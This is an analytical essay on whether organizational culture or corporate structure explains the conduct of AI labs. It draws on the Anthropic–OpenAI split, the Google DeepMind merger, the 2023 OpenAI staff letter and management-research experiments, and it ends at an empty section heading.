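# What the OpenAI–Anthropic split, the Google DeepMind merger and the 2023 OpenAI staff letter show about culture and structure in AI labs

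## The three episodes and the question they are asked to answer

An organization's culture is the set of values, norms and shared assumptions that guide its members beyond what formal rules and pay require. Management researchers have long asked whether culture changes what an organization does. The question is newer for frontier AI labs, the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that develop the most capable general AI models. Some observers explain a lab's conduct by what its people believe and expect of one another. Others explain it by structure, the formal arrangements that determine who owns the lab, who can fire its chief executive, how it pays its staff, and where its money and computing power come from. Both groups cite the same three episodes, which took place between December 2020 and November 2023.

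The earliest episode is the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and "a handful" of colleagues had told the company that their new project would probably involve less product development and more research. In 2021, Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from Google, Salesforce and Amazon by September 2023. Amodei later attributed the split to a difference of vision and a lack of trust, in an interview reported by Business Today (2026).

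On 20 April 2023 Google merged its Brain team, part of Google Research, with DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became head of the new unit. He promised greater speed and simpler decision-making in a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and gave up managing large teams, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). The Next Web described the two groups as rival camps.

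The last episode began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI (2023) announced that its board was removing Sam Altman as chief executive. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. In the letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced, they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Altman was chief executive again within days.

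### OpenAI's form from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI's directors could fire Altman without any investor's consent because of a legal form the company adopted in March 2019. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit, but donations did not cover the cost of compute, the chips and data-center capacity needed to train and run AI models. Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018. Fortune (2019) explained that rival labs often belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so did not pay market rates for server time. OpenAI (2019) said it needed billions of dollars for computing, as well as equity to attract staff. It therefore set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed limit, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for the first investors at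 100 times their money. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million stake would reach the cap once it had returned $1 billion.

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that put OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at a time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

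By 2023 Microsoft owned 49 percent of a further subsidiary. The nonprofit still governed all the for-profit entities through a company that it wholly owned (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*). Confino (2023) wrote in the week of the firing that the directors answered to no shareholders and that Microsoft could not tell them what to do. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* lists six directors: the co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the independent members Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The campaign group Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's ordinary equity in 2023 at about 2 percent, on top of its right to all profits above the caps. So the people with legal control of OpenAI had little money at stake, and the staff and investors, who had a great deal, had no vote.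 This arrangement lasted until 28 October 2025, when the company replaced the partnership with a public benefit corporation that issues ordinary stock (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

### What the two camps disagree about

The cultural explanation of the OpenAI–Anthropic split is that people who cared more about safety left and built a company that acts on their convictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* instead makes a structural argument, that the two companies' designs give them different incentives. A trust that can appoint a majority of the board supervises Anthropic, whereas OpenAI, since its restructuring, works mainly to generate income. Competition is another possible explanation, since a lab that needs billions from investors may come to act like its rivals whatever its staff believe. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe'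 alternative to OpenAI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Amodei himself concedes that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

Readers disagree about the merger and the letter in the same way. Either Brain and DeepMind had different research habits and had to learn to work together, or Google gave them one chief and one pool of compute because it had fallen behind ChatGPT, and habits had little to do with what followed. The letter, as quoted by The Guardian, accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", and its appeal to the mission can be taken at face value. Aprill and colleagues are more doubtful, remarking that the protest might have meant more if the employees had not stood to profit from a company valued at $80 billion to $90 billion.

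Getting beyond competing readings requires more precise terms. Edgar Schein defined organizational culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops as it copes with its problems, and comes to treat as the correct way to "perceive, think, and feel" about them. *Organizational Culture and Performance* (Martinez, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2015), which takes Schein's 1985 book on culture and leadership as its starting point, gives an example from hospitals. In the early 2000s, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted a five-step checklist to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, along with a program to change how staff thought about safety. Nurses were now to stop a procedure if a doctor skipped a step. A hospital can put that permission in writing, but whether a nurse dares to use it on a senior surgeon depends on culture. The median quarterly infection rate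 fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero, but because the units adopted the checklist and the culture program together, the fall alone does not show how much either contributed.

Structure, by contrast, is what you could learn from the organization's documents, such as OpenAI's rule about which directors may vote on payouts. Incentives are the part of structure that rewards or punishes behavior. For example, an engineer whose shares will gain value if a model ships this quarter has a reason to ship it, whatever her colleagues think of the model.

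Selection means differences between groups that arise from who joins, stays or leaves. A lab that hires only people who already worry about AI risk will have a worried workforce even if working there makes no one more worried. An outsider who compares that workforce with another lab's could easily think the lab's culture caused a difference that came from hiring.

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that puts people or organizations into different conditions as if at random. Suppose a school has too many applicants and fills its places by lottery. The winners and losers were alike on average before the draw, so the school probably caused any later gap between them. Without the lottery, keener families might have got the places, and their keenness alone might explain the gap.

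### Two meanings of "independent"

People who call culture an independent force may be making either of two claims. The first is about origin, that structure did not produce the culture. It may have come from the founders, or from a profession or social circle outside the firm. The second is about effect, that a different culture would lead to different conduct even if ownership, pay, board powers and the rest of the structure stayed the same, wherever the culture came from.

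Either claim can be true without the other. Two labs could have the same kind of owners, the same pay and similar people, but one of them used to pay engineers a bonus for each flaw they found in a model before release. If its engineers still report more flaws than the other lab's, because reporting flaws has become what a good colleague does there, then structure produced a habit that now changes conduct without the bonus. Conversely, a lab's founders could have deep convictions that did not come from its structure, but those convictions would have no effect if the lab did exactly what any lab with its investors and rivals would do.

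There is evidence of the flaw-bonus pattern on a much larger scale. *Corporate Culture, Societal Culture, and Institutions* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) reviews research that traces present-day norms to old technologies such as the plow, or to shocks such as slave raids and despotic foreign rule. It also describes studies of people who live in one country, under the same institutions, but came from places with different cultures. These people behave differently because they brought their culture with them but not their institutions. Their norms still affect what they do, even though they have left behind whatever first formed those norms. This evidence is about societies, and a company's culture may be much shallower than a region's, but it shows that norms can keep affecting behavior after their original cause is gone. Martinez and colleagues take the same view of organizations,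 whose culture they treat as partly a result of economic activity as well as a cause of it.

Two common arguments about AI labs fail because they confuse where a culture came from with what it does. One is that Anthropic's culture has no effect of its own because it came from the company's hiring and corporate form. The other is that the founders' values explain the company's conduct because the founders were sincere. A culture's effect matters most to anyone who wants to know whether changing the culture would change a lab's behavior. Its origin matters because it can affect how long the culture lasts. A habit created by a bonus may fade after the bonus ends, and a culture that depends on a particular owner may not survive a sale.

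### Why economists look for culture inside firms

Guiso and colleagues follow the economist Douglass North in treating culture as a society's informal institutions, and laws and constitutions as its formal ones. The two are hard to separate in a country because cultures change rarely, often over centuries, while many other things are happening. Studies of migrants solve part of this problem, but cannot show what makes a culture change. Guiso and colleagues propose the firm as a better setting, where the informal institutions are values and norms and the formal ones are pay and promotion. They give four reasons why an observer might be able to tell the two apart there.

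A firm's founding is recent and on record, and the founder can set its values then on a "blank slate". Managers can later change the culture by hiring and firing, whereas a government would have to change minds. They can also hold back the promotion of anyone who fails to adapt. Firms measure performance continuously, often by division, because pay depends on it, so a researcher can study shared norms while controlling for economic incentives. Firms also break up and merge far more often than countries do, so there are many more cases of a group of people meeting a new culture. The paper is a four-page argument with no new data, and it does not test its closing claim that culture is at least as important as formal institutions. As a list of what to look for, it fits the three episodes unevenly.

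| What helps to identify culture's effect | OpenAI–Anthropic split | Google DeepMind merger | OpenAI staff letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded founding | Yes, in 2021, by known founders | In part: the unit has a start date, but two established groups went into it | No: the company was eight years old |
| Selection of staff | Strong: the founders chose to leave, then chose whom to hire | Weaker: existing staff came under new leaders | None between the firing and the letter |
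| Measured performance | Revenue and models, yes; caution, hardly | Models and products, yes; ways of working, hardly | A single act, with an exact count |
| A split or merger | A split | A merger | Neither, only a threat to move to Microsoft |

Even where a feature is present, it can have drawbacks as well as benefits. A founder who sets a new company's values usually writes its formal rules in the same period. Anthropic's founders brought their convictions and also chose a corporate form unlike OpenAI's, so a later difference between the companies could come from either. Similarly, the power to hire and fire lets a firm change its culture quickly, but it also means that a change in culture nearly always comes with a change in who works there.

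The argument of Guiso and colleagues requires better measurement than is available for AI labs. Firms keep careful records of what they pay people for. The conduct in dispute here is more often something like holding back a model or refusing a contract, which no bonus scheme tracks and which may happen only a few times in a company's history.

People were not assigned to labs at random, either. Amodei and his colleagues chose to leave. Google's executives merged the research groups when they were trying to catch up with OpenAI, and Alphabet had already changed how it would account for DeepMind. Alba and Love noted that in February 2023, two months before the merger, Alphabet said it would move DeepMind from "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact, to its corporate costs. Altman's firing comes closest to an outside shock, since almost none of the people who signed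 the letter had any part in it. But it affected all 770 employees at once, under the same board and with the same offer from Microsoft, so there was no one at OpenAI to compare them with.

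## How culture can be separated from structure, and a laboratory merger that does it

Anyone who cites the three episodes has to work out how much of a change in conduct came from culture and how much from everything else that changed at the time. Simple algebra shows when this is possible.

Suppose the conduct in question is something countable, such as the number of weeks a lab tests a new model before release. Call it Y. In the simplest model, four things add up to it:

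Y = aC + bS + dP + eR

C measures culture, for example how strongly staff expect one another to raise doubts. S stands for structure, P for the people who work at the lab, and R for resources such as money and compute. The small letters are weights. The weight a is the number of extra weeks of testing that one more unit of culture brings when S, P and R stay the same. Culture has an independent effect if a differs from zero.

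Over an event such as a merger or a walkout, only the changes count (Δ means "change in"):

ΔY = aΔC + bΔS + dΔP + eΔR

Before-and-after comparisons are attractive for this reason. Anything about the lab that stayed the same drops out, including things nobody thought to measure.

Suppose a hypothetical lab tests its models for 4 weeks. New leaders then bring in stricter norms and a more independent board, and testing time rises to 10 weeks. If culture and structure each rose by one unit while staff and resources stayed the same, then a + b = 6, where a is the effect of culture and b the effect of structure, in weeks per unit. The data fit equally well if culture added all six weeks, three of them or none. They also fit if culture added eight weeks and the new board took away two.

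More labs where norms and board changed in the same proportion would not help separate a from b. A lab where both changes were twice as large would give 2a + 2b = 12, which is a + b = 6 doubled. If the model is right, a single lab that got the new board but kept its old norms would be enough to find both values. If its testing time rose by 2 weeks, b would be 2 and a would be 4. The real episodes are harder to analyse because staff and resources changed as well. When Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic, its culture, structure, staff and resources all differed from OpenAI's.

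### When incentives leave no room for choice

The sum is correct only if a unit of culture adds the same number of weeks under any structure, which is often not the case. In the next invented example, a lab has either a hurried or a cautious culture and faces one of three situations.

| Weeks of testing | A law fixes the time at 12 weeks | The lab can choose | Investors cut off funds after 3 weeks |
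|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried culture | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cautious culture | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Difference culture makes | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Culture matters a great deal in the middle column and not at all in the other two. This also undermines the idea of dividing an effect into shares. Suppose a hurried lab with impatient investors (3 weeks) becomes a cautious lab that can choose (10 weeks). If the investors relent first, structure adds one week and culture then adds six. If the culture changes first, it adds nothing and structure then adds seven. Both accounts are correct, so there may be no answer to what percentage of a lab's conduct culture explains, even if you know every number in the table. It makes more sense to ask whether a different culture would change conduct under the structure the lab has.

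Kets (2021) formalized this in *Organizational Design*. In the simplest case, two people share a project, and their employer cannot see who shirks. Each gets a bonus if the project succeeds. Success is certain if both work, and each shirker multiplies the chance of success by a fixed fraction.

Suppose that fraction is one half and working takes effort that each person values at $100. Whatever the other person does, each does better by shirking if the bonus is below $200 and by working if it is above $400. In between, each does better by doing what the other does. At $300, if your partner works, you net $200 by working and an expected $150 by shirking. If your partner shirks, you net an expected $50 by working and $75 by shirking. Both working and both shirking are therefore stable, and the size of the bonus doesn't determine which happens.

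In Kets's model, an organization's stories and slogans shape people's first impulse to work or to shirk. People guess that their colleagues probably feel the same impulse, and they reason from there. The more reliably the culture prompts people to work, the smaller the bonus the employer needs, though it always lies between the two thresholds. This is a theory about effort, with no data on firms, but it explains precisely how culture can be decisive over one range of incentives and irrelevant outside it.

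### Chance, comparison groups and circular explanations

If a lottery decided which organizations in a large group got a new culture, those chosen and those not chosen would have similar structure, staff and resources, just as the school lottery balanced keen families between winners and losers. An event is "as-if random" if nobody drew lots but whatever decided who was affected was unrelated to the outcome.

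In *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences*, the political scientist Thad Dunning assesses such events by how plausible the claim of as-if random assignment is, how credible the statistical model is, and how relevant the event is to the question. In the chapter *How plausible is as-if random?* (2012), he puts plausibility first. If the claim is weak, a simple difference between the averages of two groups may reflect a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. He therefore wants researchers to report their checks of the assignment before their results. They might check, for example, whether the two groups looked alike before the event.

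Random assignment is not always enough to give an unbiased estimate. *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* examines four published cases in which the researchers also needed doubtful assumptions. Suppose a lottery gives some labs a new board, and a researcher compares only those whose new board fired the chief executive with the labs that lost the lottery. The comparison could be biased, because the lottery did not determine which boards would fire someone.

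Even without a lottery, a comparison group helps. Suppose the lab that went from 4 to 10 weeks has a rival that had no new leaders and went from 4 to 6, because customers began asking both labs for more testing. Subtracting the rival's two-week increase from the lab's six-week increase leaves four weeks. This removes the effect of pressures that affected both labs equally, but the remaining four weeks still combine the effects of the new norms and the new board. The rival must also be unaffected by the event, but frontier labs watch one another closely. Google merged its research groups partly in response to OpenAI, so neither company shows what the other would have done alone.

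C is also hard to measure. Suppose an observer sees a lab hold back a model and credits its cautious culture. If her only evidence of that culture is that the lab held back the model, she has defined C as Y. Her explanation can never fail, because she can always infer a culture that matches whatever the lab did.

Researchers sometimes come close to inferring culture from the conduct it is meant to explain. *Set in Stone*, a study of culture at public companies by Li, Liu and colleagues, reviews two examples. Cronqvist and colleagues (2009) found that firms stick to similar investment and financing policies for years. They attributed this to culture, which they measured as whatever is constant about each firm, but an unchanging set of owners would produce the same pattern. Fahlenbrach and colleagues (2012) found that a bank's stock returns in the 1998 crisis predicted how it did in the financial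 crisis a decade later, and they took this as evidence of a lasting culture of risk. Their design is better because the evidence for the culture came ten years before the conduct. Still, a bank that kept the same fragile funding would also do badly in both crises. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring culture beforehand and from something other than the conduct at issue, for instance with a staff survey a year before a release decision.

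### Sixteen pictures of offices

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, went further and created the cultures they studied. They wanted to know why most corporate mergers disappoint. Field studies could not show how the firms would have done without merging. Surveys often reach only the staff who stayed, and they may remember the two companies as more alike if the merger went well. So Weber and Camerer set up tiny firms in a laboratory, with students from Caltech and Carnegie Mellon University.

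Each firm consisted of a manager and an employee, who had the same 16 pictures of people in offices. In every round, the experimenters showed the manager eight of the pictures in a certain order. The manager described them freely, and the employee had to pick the same eight in the same order. Each player earned $1 per round minus a third of a cent for every second it took, so a 50-second round paid about 83 cents and a 250-second round about 17. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles after each one.

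The early descriptions were long. One pair first described a picture as two men and a woman looking at charts on two computers, with details of their clothes and hair. Several rounds later they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". Another pair named a picture after the professor of a class they were both taking. These private codes made the pairs fast, but outsiders could not follow them.

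Weber and Camerer then merged two pairs, choosing at random which firm would take over the other. A member of the acquiring firm became manager for ten more rounds. The manager's old partner stayed on as one employee, a member of the acquired firm became the other, and the fourth person dropped out. The manager spoke to both employees at once, and each could finish separately. The pay formula stayed the same, except that the manager now received the average of the two employees' earnings.

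| Point in the 11 merger sessions | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 249 |
| Round 10 | 95 |
| Round 20, the last before the merger | 48 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 |
| First five rounds after it | 111 |
| Next five rounds | 61 |

All 11 merged firms were slower in their first five rounds than the separate pairs had been in their last five. Even the employee who already knew the manager's codes slowed down, taking 114 seconds in the first round compared with 146 for the newcomer. The newcomer had never heard of the professor, for example, so the manager had to describe the picture another way while the old partner waited. By the fourth round the two employees were equally fast. The merged firms were never as slow as complete beginners, so some of what people had learned carried over.

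To test whether a manager with two employees is slower than a manager with one, whatever codes they use, Weber and Camerer ran five control sessions in which groups of three did the task from the start, for 20 rounds. These groups were as fast as the pairs. In additional sessions, they kept the manager's role fixed throughout. The merger had the same effect, so the end of the role-swapping does not explain the slowdown either.

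A referee pointed out that the merged firm saves a salary because it needs three people instead of four. With that saving, it could take 69 seconds rather than 52 and still match the old firms. The merged firms met the 69-second mark from their sixth round on, but were considerably slower before then.

Most of the students underestimated how long the merged firm would take. Before they knew who would be in it, they saw the full records of both pairs and guessed the firm's average time over the ten rounds. The person who later dropped out could win $10 for a guess within 3 seconds of the actual average and $4 for one within 20. The average guess was 69 seconds, and the actual average was 86. Of the 43 guesses, 33 were too low.

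They also blamed one another. In one session the manager kept referring to "coffee mugs" in a picture that the newcomer knew as "cupboard in back". When she asked whether there was a cupboard, he did not know and told her to look for the mugs. Acquired employees had rated their old partner's competence at 6.7 on a 9-point scale, but rated the new manager's at 4.8. The manager's original partners gave the manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2. Managers also rated the newcomer lower, though that gap was small enough to be chance. Both members of the acquiring firm agreed that the newcomer had the harder task, but they still put part of the difficulty down to the person.

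Weber and Camerer kept pay and the task almost constant, drew everyone from the same pool of students, and used the control sessions to rule out group size. The remaining explanation is the lack of a common language, so a is not zero in the equation. But they did not merge a pair with a newcomer who had never learned any codes. Such a person would also slow the group down, so the experiment measures the effect of not sharing a language and cannot show whether merging groups with rival languages is worse than adding someone with no language. Weber and Camerer think a fresh recruit might learn faster.

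They call their version of culture a "huge simplification", which matters for the dispute about AI labs because everyone in the experiment wanted to finish quickly, nobody could quit or fire anyone, and nobody had to choose between money and a principle. The experiment makes it plausible that two research groups with the same goal and the same pay can lose time, and start to think badly of each other, merely because they have different habits. It doesn't test whether shared values would lead a lab to delay a profitable model for the sake of safety. They argue that if codes for 16 pictures cause this much trouble, the richer cultures of real companies should cause more. That may be true, but real companies also have months to plan an integration, and the students had recovered most of their speed within ten rounds.

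### Why correlation and persistence are not enough

Researchers who study real companies can examine values as well as codes, but they can't control everything else. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, looked at the websites of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that 85 percent had a section on the company's culture. The most common value was innovation, which 80 percent listed, followed by integrity and respect at 70 percent. Any company can easily claim such values, and how often or how prominently a company advertised them had no significant relation to its performance.

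The economists got a different result when they used employees' answers. The Great Place to Work Institute surveys employees at more than 1,000 American firms, and two of its questions concern the integrity of management. A firm one standard deviation higher on this measure was 0.09 standard deviations higher on profitability and 0.19 higher on Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Staff at a company that pays well may give positive answers to everything, but the link remained after the economists controlled for answers to unrelated statements, such as whether the workplace is physically safe.

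For AI labs, this is a reason to give little weight to published principles and more to what employees say about their managers. But Guiso and colleagues write that their correlations do not prove causation. A profitable company has the money to keep its promises, and its staff will then call its managers honest. Publicly traded firms also scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones, so a comparison of high-integrity and low-integrity firms will often be a comparison of different ownership structures too.

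The other common argument is that culture persists, and a culture that outlasts a company's chief executives can look like a force of its own. Li and colleagues, who have the most extensive evidence, scored 6,917 companies from 2002 to 2021 by how often executives used language about innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork when answering questions on earnings calls. Fixed differences between firms accounted for 86 percent of the variation in these scores, and differences between chief executives for 13 percent. A firm's score when it went public predicted its later scores, even after the founders had left the board and management, though the link then weakened somewhat over the years. The scores also stayed fairly stable through changes of chief executive, large acquisitions, financial distress and accounting fraud.

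If norms survive a takeover or a new chief executive, they do not just reflect whoever is in charge. But the 86 percent is a share of the variation in culture scores, so it does not establish how norms affect conduct. A fixed difference between firms also includes everything else about a firm that stays the same, so a culture may last because the voting rights, the pay system or the line of business lasted.

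The two studies also appear to conflict. In a further check with employee reviews, Li and colleagues found little change in culture when companies went public, whereas Guiso and colleagues found less integrity in public companies. One explanation is that the measures differ, since a company can lose some integrity without much effect on a total of five values. Another is that companies that go public were already different before they listed, in which case the comparison between public and private firms would reflect selection and not the effect of a listing.

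### Experiments that change norms and pay separately

A few experimenters have come closer to testing each combination of culture and incentives. In *Person-organization fit and incentives* (2017), Andersson, Huysentruyt and colleagues ran a computerized laboratory experiment in which they set both the values of an artificial organization and the way it paid people. The effect of the values depended on the pay and on the person. When the organization stressed helping others and teams competed for the prize, helpful people worked harder and selfish people worked less. When individuals competed instead, helpful people no longer worked harder than selfish people.

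An American trucking company with more than 10,000 drivers at about 300 sites provided a test at real workplaces when it started a ten-year program of lean management, a philosophy inspired by Toyota. The first phase only taught staff to value teamwork, collective responsibility and the initiative of front-line workers. Pay and formal procedures stayed the same. After a pilot, managers chose the order of the sites to save a regional manager travel time, so the order was fairly close to random. Blader, Gartenberg and colleagues (2015), in *The Real Effects of Relational Contracts*, compared 73 sites and found that drivers wasted less fuel where the first phase had begun. They regard this as preliminary, since they compared the sites only after the program had reached some of them. Sites that were easy to visit may have had better drivers to begin with.

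Three of the same researchers then randomly varied a formal practice across sites. At some sites the company publicly posted every driver's performance, and at others drivers learned only their own. *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices* (Blader, Gartenberg and Prat, 2020) reports that the result depended on the site's values. Public postings improved driving where the old individualistic culture remained and made it worse where staff had gone through the teamwork program. The gap between the two responses was 15 to 27 percent of a standard deviation, according to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Performance management and workplace culture*. Only postings with names had this effect, and the best drivers at the teamwork sites cut back their effort. The company stopped the postings when it saw the results. Someone who knew all the formal rules at these sites but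 not their values would have predicted the wrong response at many of them.

Neither trucking study varied pay, but Khan (2023) did in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, an experiment run with the government in Pakistan. Khan randomly assigned health workers in 710 communities to training that strengthened their sense of mission, to performance bonuses, or to both. The training improved home visits, which the bonus rewarded, as well as tasks that earned no bonus. The bonus alone improved only the visits. Workers who got both increased their visits by less than those who got only the bonus. In the published version, Khan (2025) reports that the training also improved the health of the children these workers served.

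This is good evidence that a sense of mission can change conduct while pay stays the same. It is less clear that the training created a culture, because a worker can become more motivated without her colleagues expecting it of her. These workers did not own shares in a company worth tens of billions of dollars, so the experiment leaves open how far a sense of mission would still guide people when it conflicted with a financial stake of that kind.

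## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020

Dario Amodei has explained his departure from OpenAI several times, and his emphasis has changed. In December 2020, in remarks OpenAI published with its announcement, he thanked Altman and told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In 2023 he told Fortune that a group inside the company had come to hold strong beliefs after making GPT-2 and GPT-3.

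Dario Amodei was more specific in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said that at OpenAI he had come to believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI models keep improving with more size, data and compute, and to think that safety had to accompany scaling. OpenAI was coming to accept scaling, he said, and safety had always been part of its "messaging", but he had his own vision of how a lab should act on it. He denied that the founders left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, although its terms had caused a lot of discussion. He also denied that they disliked commercialization, pointing out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3.

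By June 2026, Dario Amodei was speaking much more bluntly about why he left. He told Bloomberg's Emily Chang, in *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), that disagreements about safety were real but not a sufficient reason to leave, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he could not trust people who seemed dishonest and whose values were not what they claimed. NDTV also quotes him as saying that OpenAI talked a lot about doing AI "the right way" but did not convince him that it was serious. Daniela Amodei was gentler, saying that the founders were "running towards something" and not away from something, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

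These statements don't contradict one another, but a departing executive has reason to be gracious, and the head of a rival company has reason to describe his old employer as untrustworthy.

### Four years of disputes

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal gave a less flattering account in a 2026 investigation, which To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They reported that the founders did worry about safety but also spent years fighting OpenAI's other leaders over power and credit.

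The earliest disagreement came before Amodei worked at OpenAI. In early 2016 he was a researcher at Google and shared a house in San Francisco with Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. This movement uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and it took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, often visited, and one day he argued that the makers of AI should tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later saw this exchange as an example of the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

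Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. In 2017 Elon Musk, then its main funder, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to list what every employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought was needlessly cruel. That fall, a policy adviser he had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the lab could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

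After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

The leaders also fought over who would work on the language models. Alec Radford, the researcher who laid the groundwork for the GPT series, ran the project with Daniela Amodei. Brockman wanted to join, but Dario Amodei, by then research director, wanted to keep him out. Daniela offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his objections and embarrassed Radford by saying that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

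Amodei also felt that he got too little recognition. In 2018 he was angry to learn, when he was asked to check a fact on a slide, that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama. In 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice president of research, and Altman agreed. In an email to the board that November, Altman wrote that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

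The peace lasted a few months, until Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela called the executive in, and she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. By March 2020, relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela of inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she rebutted him point by point.

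Late in 2020, as a group formed around Amodei to start a new company, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company tries to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI, and he put OpenAI in this category. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Weeks later he, Daniela and nearly a dozen other employees had left.

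Most of this history depends on what people remember, or choose to tell, about a quarrel with a company they now compete with. The 2019 email and the 2020 memo deserve more weight because they date from the time. The memo fits Amodei's claim that he did not object to commerce itself, since he wanted a quarter of the ideal company to be commercial. It also shows that he was thinking about the balance between products and safety work when he left. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, likewise reports that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI overemphasized commercial products. So Amodei's later denial about commercialization is true only in a narrow sense.

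The memo's percentages are hard to interpret because Hagey and Jin don't report what the figures measured. If 75 percent referred to staff time, a lab could meet the target and still release models as fast as its rivals. If it referred to how often the lab should put the public good ahead of revenue, the lab might have to turn down most of its business. Amodei was about to start a company with some of his colleagues, so he may have written the memo partly to win them over.

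### OpenAI's side, and who scaled GPT

In OpenAI's announcement of the departure, Altman said that the lab's focus on safety research had never been stronger and that making AI safer was a company-wide priority.

Several details in the Journal's investigation also favor Altman and Brockman. Altman gave Amodei the promotion he asked for, kept Brockman off the language project and went in person to ask Amodei to stay. Brockman's position in the 2016 argument, that the public should know what was coming, was also a matter of principle. Someone who shared it could say that Amodei wanted to leave the future of AI to a small circle of insiders.

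Amodei's charge that Altman was dishonest is harder to settle. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that people inside OpenAI again accused Altman of being manipulative and dishonest when he briefly lost his job in 2023, and that an internal investigation later cleared him. The later accusations make it less likely that Amodei's complaint was just a personal grudge, but neither they nor the investigation establishes what happened in 2020.

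Another objection, from people who share the founders' fears, is that Amodei and his colleagues did as much as anyone to speed up the technology they warned about. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best available chips, and Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all of them at once. Some OpenAI researchers preferred to scale up more gradually. In the chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), Hao writes that much of what later made OpenAI a commercial success began as safety work. Examples include scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, compute and size, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

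Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should build large models as quickly as possible but not release them immediately. It would then be ahead of less careful developers and have time to make the models safe. Critics reply that GPT-3 alerted researchers at other labs to the potential of large models, so building it took away some of the time it was meant to provide.

The founders may have been sincere even if the critics are right, but the disagreement at OpenAI then looks narrower than people often assume. Amodei, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all supported training GPT-3 at an unprecedented scale, which doesn't fit the popular story that the cautious people left and the reckless ones stayed. They disagreed about who should control the work and how to release it.

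### Culture, structure or personal conflict

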